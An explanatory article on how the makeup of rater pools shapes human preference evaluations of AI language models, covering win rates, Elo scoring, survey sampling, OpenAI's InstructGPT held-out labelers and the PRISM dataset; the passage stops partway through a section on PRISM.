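# Who the raters are: demographic and cultural representativeness in human preference evaluation of AI models

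## What a win rate measures and whom the raters stand for

Human preference evaluation is a way of judging AI language models by asking people which of two answers they prefer. A person types a question or instruction (the prompt), reads a reply from each of two models, and picks one. Developers publish the results when they release a new model, and public leaderboards use them to rank models. Many requests to chatbots, such as help wording a condolence letter, have no single correct answer, so human judgement is often the best available measure of quality. The votes are combined into a single percentage or score, but people differ in the answers they like, so a different group of raters might have produced a different result for the same two models.

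### From votes to scores

The best-known evaluation of this kind is Arena, originally Chatbot Arena, a public website that Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) describe in *Chatbot Arena*. A visitor enters any prompt, two unnamed models answer side by side, and the visitor votes for one of them or presses "tie" or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Its designers asked visitors to compare answers instead of scoring them out of ten because they thought it hard to get so many different people to apply the same grading standard.

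Later evidence mostly supports them. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions stayed fixed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, and individual voters also became more likely to cast one. Among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share fell during 2023, when there were far fewer votes, but showed no trend in 2024. So people's standard for a good enough answer changed within a year, though their judgment of which answer was better stayed roughly the same.

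A win rate is the share of comparisons that a model wins, usually with a tie counted as half a win. Out of 100 comparisons, 50 wins, 12 ties and 38 losses make a win rate of 56%. Many evaluations count "both are bad" as a tie, including *3D GameDev Arena* (2026), in which people compare browser games built by AI agents. This convention pulls results towards 50%. In the votes that Chen and colleagues studied, about 36% named no winner. If the stronger model wins two thirds of the remaining 64%, its win rate is 61%. The convention also gives the same 50% win rate for people who find both models useless in their language and people who are equally happy with both.

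*Judging with Confidence* (2025) formally defines the win rate as an average over prompts and over the answers sampled from each model. A win rate computed from human votes is also an average over raters, but the definition does not include them.

The opponent matters as well. A model that has met only weak rivals will have a flattering percentage, which is why *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) rejects raw win rates as overall quality scores. The usual remedy is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each AI model one strength, ξ, and derives the chance of a win from the difference between two strengths:

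P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ξ_A − ξ_B))

A computer then finds the strengths that best fit all the votes at once, so beating a strong opponent raises a model's estimated strength more than beating a weak one. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) explains that Arena's fit counts each tie as one win and one loss, and counts every decisive vote twice so that all votes carry equal weight.

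Leaderboards usually print these strengths on the Elo scale, which comes from chess:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^−(R_A − R_B)/400)

Here R is the printed score. A 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1, a 100-point lead means a 64% chance of winning, and a 50-point lead means a 57% chance of winning. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) notes that the factor of 400 is a convention that sets the reporting scale and does not change the fitted probabilities.

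The gaps at the top of current leaderboards are much smaller. In the week of 16 to 22 November 2026, the first model on Arena's overall ranking had 1527 points, the second 1520 and the eighteenth 1490, according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026) from the Chinese technology site IT之家. By the formula, the first model should win 51% of votes against the second and 55% against the eighteenth.

Giving each model a single strength score also means using one ranking for everybody. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 50, then A leads C by 150 and should beat it 70% of the time, whoever is voting. The basic statistical model cannot represent a group of people who rank the three C, B, A. It combines their votes with everyone else's, which shifts the scores towards a compromise. Chiang and colleagues calculate Arena's margins of error with a method that is valid even when votes do not follow the formula exactly,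 but those margins still apply to an average over all voters.

### Who does the judging

The rater pool is everyone whose judgements enter an evaluation. The target population is the group someone wants to draw a conclusion about, such as a company's customers or the adults of a country. Evaluations often leave the target population unstated. In *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*, a course for survey researchers, Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter (2026) raise the same problem for the people who label training data, and ask what the target population for that work is.

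A held-out rater is a person who judges a model but supplied none of the feedback used to train it. Developers use held-out raters because a model may have picked up the particular tastes of the people whose feedback trained it, and those people would then rate it too highly. Using held-out raters does not by itself make the pool more representative of the target population, since a developer who recruits them through the same channel, in the same country, may get more people of the same kind.

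The terms survey researchers use for how a sample is recruited also describe pools of raters well. *Probability and Nonprobability Samples in Surveys* (Bailey and Brick, 2024) defines a probability sample as one in which every member of the population has a known, nonzero chance of selection. A typical American survey of this kind starts by drawing home addresses at random from the postal service's list. Researchers can justify a margin of error because they know those chances.

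In a quota sample, the researcher decides how many women, how many people under 30 and so on to include, and recruiters fill the places with whomever they can get. All three leading US pollsters did this in 1948, and all three named the wrong winner of the presidential election. Baker, Brick and colleagues (2013), in *Report of the AAPOR Task Force on Non-Probability Sampling*, recount that interviewers had picked people who were somewhat better educated and better off. (AAPOR is the American Association for Public Opinion Research.)

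An opt-in panel is a standing list of people who have agreed to answer surveys, usually for rewards. Gallup describes panel companies recruiting through airline loyalty lists, professional associations and online advertisements, and most panels let people sign up uninvited. Nobody can calculate the chance that a given person ends up on such a list. Eckman and colleagues point out that the crowdwork platforms that supply many AI raters recruit in much the same way. Researchers often correct an opt-in panel's mix of ages and sexes with quotas, but Bailey and Brick warn that quotas cannot remove the bias in who joined.

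Arena's voters select themselves even more freely because they find the site, write their own prompts and vote as often as they like. Chiang and colleagues expected most of them to be hobbyists and researchers keen to try the latest models, and 77% of the early conversations were in English. The vote log that Chen and colleagues analysed includes the language of the prompt but not the voter's age, country or occupation.

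The way respondents are recruited can affect a survey's accuracy. *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* reports a 2021 Pew Research Center study that put the same questions to 29,937 US adults, split between three probability-based panels and three opt-in samples. Pew checked the answers against official figures on 28 subjects, such as smoking and food stamps. The probability-based panels were off by an average of 2.6 percentage points and the opt-in samples by 5.8, even though the opt-in samples had quotas for age, sex, race and education and were weighted the same way.

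The errors varied widely by group. Pew's companion chapter, *Assessing the accuracy of estimates among demographic subgroups*, put the average error in opt-in samples at 2.6 points for people aged 65 and over, 10.8 for Hispanic adults and 11.2 for those aged 18 to 29. It traced much of this to people who click "Yes" to almost everything and probably also misstate their age and ethnicity. The questions were about facts of people's lives, so the errors may not be the same size for preferences between chatbots. But evaluators who report what young raters prefer usually rely on self-reported ages.

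Probability samples also have problems. Some prominent political polls now get answers from only 1% or 2% of the people they contact, and Bailey and Brick describe a high-quality Pew poll in which the share of young people was 10 percentage points too low. They conclude that random contact still limits bias but no longer removes it.

Collecting more responses does little to correct for an unrepresentative sample. In 1936 the *Literary Digest* collected 2.3 million straw-poll ballots and predicted the wrong winner of the presidential election. More recently, *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compares two surveys from India in 2021 with the official count of first COVID-19 vaccinations. The survey with about 25,000 respondents was off by 37 percentage points on average, and the one with about 2,700 was off by 14. Like the *Digest*'s ballot count,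 Arena's large vote totals don't show who did not take part.

### How the mix of raters sets the result

A pooled win rate is a weighted average of subgroup win rates, meaning win rates computed only from raters who share some recorded trait. The weights are the groups' shares of the votes:

pooled win rate = (share of A × win rate in A) + (share of B × win rate in B)

In an invented example, a developer compares a new model with its predecessor. People in group A prefer the new model 60% of the time, and people in group B prefer it 40% of the time. The rows below differ only in how the raters are recruited.

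| Share of votes from group A | Calculation | Reported win rate | Equivalent Elo lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 40 | 56% | +42 |
| 50% | 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 40 | 50% | 0 |
| 30% | 0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × 40 | 46% | −28 |

Depending on the row, the new model is a clear improvement, no improvement or a step back. The score moves by 70 Elo points from the top row to the bottom, nearly twice the distance between first and eighteenth place on Arena that November. Real groups' win rates may well differ by less than 20 percentage points, and the actual difference has to be measured. The distortion equals the gap between the groups' win rates multiplied by the gap between A's share of the pool and A's share of the target population. If either gap is zero, the pooled figure is right for that population, so a lopsided pool does no harm when the groups agree.

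The weights are shares of votes, which may differ from shares of people. In the Arena data that Chen and colleagues studied, the most active 1% of voter identifiers cast 22% of the votes.

An evaluator who knows the makeup of the target population can redo the calculation with that population's shares. If the pool is 80% A and the population 30% A, the corrected figure is 46%. This method is called post-stratification. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026), the HUMAINE study, applies it with census weights. The study also uses hierarchical estimation, which makes the figures for small groups more stable by drawing on the rest of the data. According to Baker and colleagues, post-stratification removes the bias only if, within each group, whether people take part is unrelated to the answers they would give. Arena would not meet this condition if young enthusiasts like different answers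 from other young people, and giving the enthusiasts more weight would not correct the bias.

A subgroup's win rate is also an average, so a figure of 60% could mean that six in ten members always prefer the new model, or that every member prefers it on six prompts in ten. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes stable differences between people from one person's inconsistency from day to day. Observing that inconsistency requires repeated judgements by the same people. Where raters write their own prompts, as on Arena, a gap between two groups may come from differences in what they asked rather than in what they like.

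### Three meanings of "people prefer this model"

Suppose the developer in the example recruits the pool that is 80% A, gets 56% and announces that people prefer the new model.

The announcement may mean only that the people who took part preferred the new model on average. Honest counting and enough votes are sufficient to support that claim. Some researchers limit their claims to their own raters in this way. *Video2World* (2026), which had people compare AI-built reconstructions of scenes from video, states that its margins of error hold for its own rater group and that it did not resample the raters.

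Most readers will take the announcement to be about a target population, such as everyone who will use the product. Whether it is true of that population depends on how raters entered the pool or on whether their votes were soundly reweighted. The claim is true if 80% of users are A but false if only 30% are, and in the second case more votes from the same pool would only make the developer more confident of the wrong answer.

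It could also mean that every group within the population prefers the new model. That is false here regardless of the mix of groups, because group B prefers the old one. A pooled win rate cannot establish this even with a perfect random sample of the users, because the pooled rate would also be 56% if both groups were at 56%. The evaluator has to decide which groups count, record who belongs to them, and report each one separately, which takes many more votes.

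### How many votes a group needs

Chance alone will move a win rate. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard formula: with n independent votes and a true share p, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), and a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side. Near 50%, that makes about ±10 points for 100 votes and ±5 for 400. Halving the margin takes four times as many votes. (Ties narrow it a little, because a half-win sits close to the average.)

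Differences between groups are harder to measure, because each group's win rate has its own sampling error. With 400 votes in each group, the margin of error on the difference is ±7 points, so a 6-point gap between younger and older raters could easily be noise. An evaluator needs nearly 1,600 votes from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 5 points.

Reweighting also reduces precision. Langer Research, which publishes an online margin-of-error calculator called *MoE Machine*, gives a rule for finding the size of an unweighted sample with the same precision as a weighted one. By that rule, 1,000 votes from the pool that is 80% A, reweighted to a population that is 30% A, are as precise as about 390 unweighted votes. The margin of error grows from ±3 points to ±5 because 200 votes from group B now make up 70% of the result. Langer Research also cautions that such margins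 require a probability sample. For opt-in raters and website visitors, they cover only the random variation in sampling people like those who took part.

All these figures assume independent votes, but votes by the same person are not independent. For example, 40 people might cast ten votes each, for 400 in total. If each person always votes for the same model, the 400 votes are only as informative as 40 independent ones, and the margin is ±15 points instead of ±5. With a milder correlation of 0.2 between one person's votes, it is about ±8. Stable differences in taste between people widen the margin, so the problem is worst where preferences differ most.

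The standard fix is to use clustered standard errors, which account for related observations. Miller applies them to test questions that share a reading passage, and on one benchmark the corrected standard error was three times the uncorrected one. The same method works for multiple votes by one person, provided the evaluator can tell which votes came from the same person. Arena's public log identifies voters by network address, so people who share a connection may be counted as one voter, and someone who uses two connections may be counted as two.

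Testing more groups also makes a false alarm more likely. A study might divide its raters by age, region and occupation into 22 groups and test each for a difference at the 5% level, which gives each test a 5% chance of a false alarm. If no real differences exist and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^22, or 68%. Overlapping groups change that number somewhat, but the problem remains. The crudest correction divides the 5% by 22, which widens the margin for a group of 400 from ±5 points to nearly ±8. Chiang and colleagues print Arena's intervals both with and without a correction of this kind, and software such as *evalci* (2026) can apply such corrections.

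Picking out the lowest win rate makes the problem worse. Suppose all 22 groups are actually split 50–50 and each casts 100 votes. The lowest of the 22 observed win rates will average around 40%, the same as for group B in the example, where the dislike was real. With 400 votes per group, it will average about 45%. Any method that chooses between models by their worst group has to account for this, as does a journalist scanning a table for the group a new model serves worst. New votes from that group would show whether the shortfall is real.

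## OpenAI's held-out labelers for InstructGPT (2022)

OpenAI introduced held-out raters to the evaluation of instruction-following models with InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 that it trained on human feedback and described eight months before launching ChatGPT. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked whether people who had no part in the training would like the model as much as the people who had.

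The worry was reasonable because the same small team shaped the model at two points. First, contractors, whom the paper calls labelers, wrote good answers to prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The labelers then ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 further prompts. OpenAI used these rankings to train a reward model to predict which answer a labeler would prefer. It then used reinforcement learning, a kind of automated trial and error, to make InstructGPT more likely to give answers that the reward model scored highly.

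The reward model applies the Bradley–Terry formula to single answers instead of whole models, so where labelers disagree, it learns a compromise.

### Screening and instructions

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance site Upwork and the data-labeling company Scale AI. Candidates first took a screening test with four parts:

- They flagged sensitive text, such as toxic, sexual or political passages, and researchers compared the flags with their own.
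- They ranked answers by quality, and researchers again compared the results with their own.
- They wrote answers to delicate prompts, which researchers graded from 1 to 7.
- They named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech.

OpenAI looked for roughly 75% agreement on the first two parts and a grade of 6 on the third, but made the final choice subjectively. The fourth part substituted for recruiting by background, which Ouyang and colleagues say they could not do for legal reasons.

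The labelers also had training sessions, long written instructions and a chat room where researchers answered their questions. For the final evaluations, OpenAI instructed them to look for answers that were helpful, truthful and harmless, and usually to put truth and harmlessness first. While producing the training data, they had been instructed to put helpfulness first. In the final evaluations, a much more helpful answer could still win if it was only slightly less truthful or harmless and the subject was not a high-stakes one such as medical advice. In borderline cases, labelers were to choose the answer they would rather get from a customer assistant. OpenAI also asked them to skip prompts whose task was very unclear.

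### The held-out test

For the test, OpenAI hired a separate set of labelers from the same vendors. These labelers produced no training data and did not take the screening test. Ouyang and colleagues do not say how many there were.

Both groups compared answers from several models with answers from a common baseline, a large GPT-3 model fine-tuned only on the written demonstrations. The held-out labelers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the training labelers did, and they put every size of InstructGPT well ahead of GPT-3. Their win rates appear only as points on a graph. In the paper's best-known result, labelers directly compared the largest InstructGPT and GPT-3 models and preferred InstructGPT 85 ± 3% of the time.

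Ouyang and colleagues also measured how often two labelers made the same choice. Training labelers agreed with each other 72.6 ± 1.5% of the time and held-out labelers 77.3 ± 1.3%. These rates allow for considerable dissent from the majority choice. If a share p of raters prefers the first of two answers, two randomly chosen raters agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². An 84–16 split on every comparison would produce 73% agreement, and an 87–13 split would produce 77%. In practice, the split varies from nearly unanimous on some comparisons to nearly even on others.

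An agreement rate also does not show whether the same people are in the minority each time, which would suggest stable differences in taste. The training data cannot be used to check this because, to save money, most comparisons were labeled by only one OpenAI contractor each.

In a second experiment, OpenAI measured how much less accurately reward models predict the choices of new labelers. It split its labelers into five groups, trained a reward model on the choices of four groups and tested it on the fifth, then repeated this with each group left out in turn. The reward models correctly predicted 72.4 ± 0.4% of choices by labelers whose data they had trained on, and 69.6 ± 0.9% of choices by the group left out. Guessing would get 50%, so the models lost about an eighth of their advantage over guessing. That is a small loss, but all five groups came from one team that had worked together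 under the same researchers.

### Who the labelers were

OpenAI sent its labelers a voluntary, anonymous survey, and 19 people answered.

| Trait | Answers |
| --- | --- |
| Nationality | Filipino 22%, Bangladeshi 22%, American 17%; Albanian, Brazilian, Canadian, Colombian, Indian, Uruguayan and Zimbabwean 5% each |
| Age | 26.3% were 18 to 24, 47.4% were 25 to 34, 21.1% were 35 to 54, 5.3% were 55 to 64, and nobody was older |
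| Highest education | High school 10.5%, undergraduate degree 52.6%, master's degree 36.8%, doctorate 0% |

Only 19 of the 40 labelers replied to the survey, so the percentages represent very few people, and those who did not reply may have been different. The nationality figures are consistent with 18 answers, in which case 22% is four people and 5% is one. Fourteen of the 19 respondents were under 35, and 17 had a university degree.

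Ouyang and colleagues give no separate figures for the held-out labelers, so readers cannot check whether the two groups differed in age or nationality. The survey's list of ethnicities also had no South Asian entry, so the Bangladeshi and Indian respondents probably picked Southeast Asian as the nearest option. Ten people gave that as their ethnicity, although the only Southeast Asian nationality in the results is Filipino, with four people.

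### What the result supports

The held-out labelers liked InstructGPT about as much as the original labelers did, so the model probably had not merely learned the quirks of 40 particular people. But the new labelers came from the same vendors and presumably worked from the same instructions, so the test shows only that the preference extends to more people of that kind. It did not cover people over 65, people who would never take paid online work, or people who use a chatbot in Tamil. Over 96% of the prompts were in English.

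Ouyang and colleagues call the held-out test preliminary and say it leaves open how the models would do with broader groups of users, and on prompts where people disagree about what the model should do. They say the training fits GPT-3 to the preferences of "a specific group of people (mostly our labelers and researchers)" and not to human values in general. The researchers are included because they wrote the instructions and decided the hard cases. OpenAI's customers also had an influence, since they wrote most of the prompts, and for most of the project they came from a waiting list that had started with OpenAI's own employees. Ouyang and colleagues also suggest that when a text affects a minority group, labelers from that group might deserve extra weight. That would require knowing who the labelers are and having several of them judge the same text.

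The two groups were likely to agree because they were comparing InstructGPT with GPT-3, which often failed to do the task at all. In one example from the paper, a user asks in French for a short story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece. GPT-3 responds with three more story assignments, while InstructGPT writes the story. People with very different tastes would choose the story. A win rate of 85% corresponds to a lead of about 300 Elo points, eight times the gap between first and eighteenth place on Arena in November 2026. Two groups could easily agree when the gap is that large and still disagree about which of two good models is better.

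The prompts also left little room for disagreement about values. Labelers tagged 0.8% of the test prompts as asking for a moral judgement and 11.2% as asking for an opinion. If a population disliked every answer InstructGPT gave to the moral questions but otherwise voted like the labelers, InstructGPT's overall win rate would be less than one percentage point lower.

The unscreened held-out labelers agreed with one another 4.7 points more often than the screened ones, a larger gap than the margins of error can account for. A pool can therefore reach 77% agreement without this screening test. Screening could still raise agreement, since two of the test's four parts rewarded agreement with the researchers, and the comparison does not rule this out. OpenAI kept revising its instructions during the project, and the two groups may have judged different prompts or worked at different times. A fair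 test would give the same pairs of answers to screened and unscreened raters from one source.

The instructions are a more likely source of agreement, though the study had no comparison group that worked without them. If labelers are told that truth usually comes before helpfulness, one who likes bold, useful answers and one who likes cautious answers will often vote the same way despite their different tastes. The result can therefore help OpenAI judge whether a model meets its standard, but it doesn't necessarily show what people like.

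Some evidence suggests that the labelers' instructions affected the model itself. When asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict this accurately and listed factors such as the cannonball's weight. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that it hedged partly because they had told labelers to reward humility about what one knows. They did not test this by changing the instructions.

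### What developers disclose in 2025 and 2026

A survey of 19 people is thin evidence, but developers now often publish less. Chalkidis (2025), in *Decoding Alignment*, reviewed three years of public documents on six model families: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. One of his ten questions was how the developer hired, selected and prepared the people who gave feedback. The documents mostly described the kind of feedback those people gave, and contained little about how developers chose and trained them or how their backgrounds might have influenced the data. Chalkidis left out the French developer Mistral because its documents barely discussed the subject. His review mainly covers feedback for training, so it is only indirect evidence about evaluation raters.

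*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the best-known index of openness among AI developers, also has no indicator on the people who compare a model's answers in preference tests. It scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. The average fell from 58 points in 2024 to just under 41, though more than half of the indicators were new and some of the old ones had become stricter. One indicator covers the pay, location and legal protection of people who create training data. Two others cover which outside organisations tested the model before release and which were hired to assess its risks.

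The largest developers disclosed little even about training data. One of the 12 indicators on how companies acquire data concerns workers. Google and Meta each satisfied four of the 12, Anthropic three, OpenAI one and xAI none. IBM satisfied all 12, so a company can publish this information.

Wan and colleagues also checked whether outsiders could repeat the companies' tests of what their models can do. Twelve of the 13 companies published results, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts. To repeat a human preference test, an outsider would also need the instructions and a similar set of raters.

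Recent system cards, the long reports that developers publish with new models, give few details about raters. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, has one paragraph on crowd workers. According to that paragraph, Anthropic finds them through data work platforms, and they choose between answers, evaluate safety and try to provoke bad behaviour. Anthropic commits to fair pay and safe working conditions there but does not give the workers' number, countries, ages or languages. The card's table of contents lists dozens of evaluations but describes none as a human preference test. Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 also has a section on crowd workers.

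The three-paragraph section on data and training in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) does not mention human raters. System cards deal largely with safety, and a company may describe its raters elsewhere. Still, the legal obstacle that OpenAI described in 2022 concerned whom it could hire, and did not stop it from asking raters about themselves after hiring them and publishing the totals.

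Developers do sometimes identify raters by profession. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.2 in December 2025, it promoted the model's result on GDPval, OpenAI's own test of professional work. The model matched or beat human experts 70.9% of the time, according to Fortune (2025), and AI News reported that expert human judges made the comparisons, on tasks from 44 occupations. For a test of professional work, expertise is probably the most important thing to know about a judge. But the 70.9% counts ties as full wins, and it would be lower if they counted as half a win, as is usual. It also pools all 44 occupations, so it could hide large differences between fields.

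## PRISM: 1,500 people from 75 countries rate 21 models

OpenAI told its labelers what to look for in a good answer and published no background figures for its held-out raters. In late 2023, PRISM, a project led from the University of Oxford, instead let 1,500 people judge answers by any standard they liked and linked every rating to a profile of the person who gave it (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*).

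### Survey and conversations

Participants first filled in a survey about their age, gender, ethnicity, religion, education, country and use of chatbots. They also wrote a few sentences about their values and how an AI model should behave. Then 1,396 of the 1,500 talked to language models on a website the researchers had set up, and had 8,011 conversations in total. The two stages took 70 minutes on average, and participants earned £9 an hour.

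Kirk and colleagues asked each person to have six conversations: two about anything, two about something that mattered to them or represented their values, and two about something on which people in their community or country disagree. This produced many conversations about abortion, religion and the Israel–Palestine conflict, whereas few of the prompts in OpenAI's test had called for a moral judgement.

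The participant started each conversation by writing a prompt. Up to four models, drawn at random from 21, answered it, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The website recorded the slider's position as a score from 1 to 100 but hid the number so that people would not anchor later scores on earlier ones. The highest-scoring model then continued the conversation alone, giving two answers at each turn, so the researchers ranked the models only on their opening answers.

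The researchers also told the models to use at most 50 words, because raters tend to favour longer answers and because reading four long answers is tiring. Most models exceeded the limit, and the average answer was 89 words. Opening answers scored about 2.7 points higher on average for each extra 100 characters, so the limit did not remove the influence of length.

### Who took part

All participants came from Prolific, a website where people do paid research tasks. In the UK and the US, Prolific filled quotas for age, gender and ethnicity based on the census. Kirk and colleagues planned for 300 people in each of these countries and recruited 341 in the UK and 386 in the US. Elsewhere they ran 31 smaller recruitment drives, which ranged from 88 people in South Africa to one in Iceland. They balanced men and women in these drives where they could.

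The two larger samples did not match the census closely. The researchers left out people with incomplete sets of conversations and trimmed overrepresented groups, which reduced the UK sample to 243 and the US sample to 230. Some groups' shares were still off by up to about seven percentage points, with too few people over 65 in the UK and too many white people in the US. Other groups were missing altogether. Kirk and colleagues had no Asian women aged 45 to 54 to add, for example, and reweighting cannot correct for a group with no members.

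Participants were born in 75 countries but lived in 38, and 48% of them lived in the US or the UK. Twenty-three of the birth countries had only one participant each, and nobody in the study lived in India, China or Nigeria. Participants had to be fluent in English, and 99% of the text is in English. About 59% had a university degree, 65% were white and 7% were 65 or older. They were a much more varied group than the 40 contractors who labeled data for InstructGPT, but they were still English-speaking online workers.

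### Why one person's 70 may not equal another's

Suppose one participant usually gives answers about 70 points and another usually gives about 15. The second may be a harsh marker, or may belong to a community whose questions all the models handle badly, which would make the low scores important evidence. Kirk and colleagues say they cannot separate the two explanations with their data. Rescaling everyone's scores to the same average and spread removes the harsh marking but would also hide real dissatisfaction.

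A few participants happened to type the same prompt and receive the same answer. Eight people who typed "hello" got the reply "Hello! How can I assist you today?", and their scores ranged from 21 to 100. Three people asked whether God exists, got the answer "yes", and gave it 71, 17 and 17. Across 40 such cases, the highest and lowest scores were 35 points apart on average. Deep differences in values are unlikely to explain a 79-point gap in scores for a greeting, so some of the variation probably comes from how people use the slider.

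People were more consistent with themselves, at least when two models gave them identical answers, which usually appeared side by side. The median difference between the two scores was one point and the mean was 5.8. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) searched all of PRISM for near-identical exchanges that the same person had rated. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method OpenAI used for InstructGPT.) In 136 of 683 such pairs, the scores differed by at least 15 points. One person scored the same routine greeting 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that some ratings express no preference, because people asked for an opinion will give one even if they have none.

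Turning ratings into comparisons avoids part of the problem. The researcher compares only answers that one person scored together and records which scored higher, so a harsh rater's 20 against 5 counts as much as a generous rater's 75 against 70. Four answers scored together yield six comparisons. Kirk and colleagues obtained 35,320 comparisons from the 1,246 participants who had equal numbers of the three kinds of conversation.

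Converting ratings to comparisons discards how strongly people felt, since 95 against 5 and 60 against 50 both become one win. It also discards how good the answers were overall, so four terrible answers can produce the same comparisons as four excellent ones, much as Arena counts "both are bad" votes as ties. Kirk and colleagues collected ratings because they can be converted to comparisons, but not the other way around. In hindsight, they thought it might have been better to make people rank the answers, or to collect both ratings and rankings.

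People's ratings and rankings of models do not always agree. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a second study, for which a team including three of the original researchers brought back 530 participants in 2025. Each participant talked to four models, then rated and ranked them. The two methods produced the same favourite only 69% of the time.

Because the slider is imprecise, the original study treated scores within five points of each other as a tie. This brings back some of the dependence on how people use the scale, since someone who scores only between 40 and 60 will produce more ties than someone who uses the whole scale. Kirk and colleagues found that changing the threshold had little effect on the top and bottom of the ranking but changed the ranks of models in the middle.

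Differences in how raters used the scale had little effect on the overall ranking of the models. Average raw scores and average rescaled scores put the models in the same order, because models were assigned at random and harsh raters therefore lowered every model's average by about the same amount. Random assignment also protects rankings within one group, but not a claim that young people rate a model ten points higher than old people do, which directly compares scores from different people.

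### How much the rankings change by region

Kirk and colleagues combined the comparisons using Pairwise Rank Centrality. This method starts with any model as the provisional winner and picks a challenger at random. The challenger takes over with a probability equal to its share of wins against the current winner, and the process repeats many times. Each model's score is the share of time it spends as the provisional winner. If there were only two models and one won 60% of their comparisons, its score would be 60%. Like the Bradley–Terry model, this method gives each model a single score, so the researchers ran it separately on different groups.

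PRISM highlights three changes from the overall ranking, involving Google's palm-2, Meta's llama-7b and mistral-7b from the French developer Mistral. The groups are based on where people were born. The last column is an estimate from the average number of answers each participant rated, and the real numbers are probably lower because not everyone was included in this analysis.

| Model | Region of birth | Change in rank | People | Rated answers per model |
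| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| palm-2 | United States | down 4 places | 338 | about 320 |
| llama-7b | Asia | down 7 places | 60 | about 60 |
| mistral-7b | Africa | up 7 places | 118 | about 110 |

Kirk and colleagues also measured how much the ranking changes by chance. They drew 100 participants at random, ranked the models again, and repeated this 1,000 times. Each sample provided about 96 rated answers per model. At that size, noise spread the scores fairly evenly among the top ten models, so which one came first depended heavily on who was in the sample.

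The Asian group is smaller than those random samples and the African group is only slightly larger, so a move of seven places in either could be mostly luck. The three changes were also among the more striking of up to 189 (21 models in nine regions), and some of that many will be large by chance. The American change is the smallest of the three and has the most data behind it. A direct test would draw random groups of 60 from the whole pool and count how often llama-7b falls seven places.

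The regional labels are also imprecise. Of the 118 people born in Africa, 91 were born in South Africa. Only 18 participants lived in Asia outside the Middle East, all in Japan or South Korea, so most of the 60 people born in Asia had moved away.

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) tries to explain two of the shifts with a method that turns a set of choices into written principles. The paper applied it to 30 choices in which participants from one region, evidently Africa, preferred mistral-7b to another model, and to 80 in which participants from another region, evidently Asia, rejected llama-7b. The principles for the first group strongly favoured concise answers, while those for the second often favoured more detail. The paper selected these choices because they fit the reported pattern, so they can suggest an explanation for the pattern but cannot confirm that it exists.

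### Different people ask different questions

A group may rank models differently because its members ask about different things. Kirk and colleagues give the example of men asking about aliens more often than women do, and GPT-4 answering such questions poorly. Men would then appear to dislike GPT-4 even if men and women agreed about every answer. PRISM's design creates this problem because, as *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) notes, the person who starts each conversation also rates the answers.

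The topics participants raised varied with their personal traits. PRISM used software to sort 70% of opening prompts into 22 topics, then estimated how each trait affected the chance of raising each topic. Of these effects, 11% were significant at a threshold where chance alone would produce 1%. Women and non-binary people asked more about gender and LGBTQ+ issues than men did, and older people asked more about elections and travel than younger people did. Americans asked more about abortion than participants from any other region.

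The subject of a conversation also affected which models did well. The small open model zephyr-7b ranked high in conversations about controversial subjects but not in conversations where raters could choose any subject, while Anthropic's claude-2 showed the opposite pattern. So a group that brought up more controversial subjects would appear to like zephyr-7b.

Kirk and colleagues tried to limit the problem by ranking the models using only participants with equal numbers of the three kinds of conversation, which prevents one group from contributing more controversial conversations than another. But Americans could still discuss abortion in their controversial conversations while Australians discussed something else. The researchers also compared men's and women's scores for each model within each topic, although many of these combinations of gender, model and topic included only a few people.

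Finally, PRISM looked for nearly identical prompts and found 273 clusters, averaging just under four prompts each. Of these clusters, 84% were at least as diverse as a random draw would be. Fourteen prompts asked whether God exists, half from religious people and half from non-religious people. So people of different backgrounds sometimes ask the same thing. But participants chose their own prompts, and the clusters are too small to show whether one region would still rank the models differently if everyone judged the same answers.

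The same difficulty affects comparisons between evaluations. Among 14 models that appeared in both PRISM and Arena, OpenAI's GPT models did significantly worse in PRISM, while some open models, including zephyr-7b, did better. PRISM's participants were more diverse, but they were also paid, and they asked far more questions about values and far fewer about coding. Any of these differences could explain the results.

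Whether to remove differences in questions depends on what the evaluator wants to know. A company choosing a model for South African customers should include the questions South Africans ask, but a researcher who wants to know whether South Africans have different tastes has to hold the questions fixed.

### Choosing a model for other people

The third case study asked what happens when one group's preferences decide which model everyone gets. Ideally, Kirk and colleagues would have trained a new model on each group's feedback. They approximated this with the ratings they already had, first for the US sample and then for the UK one:

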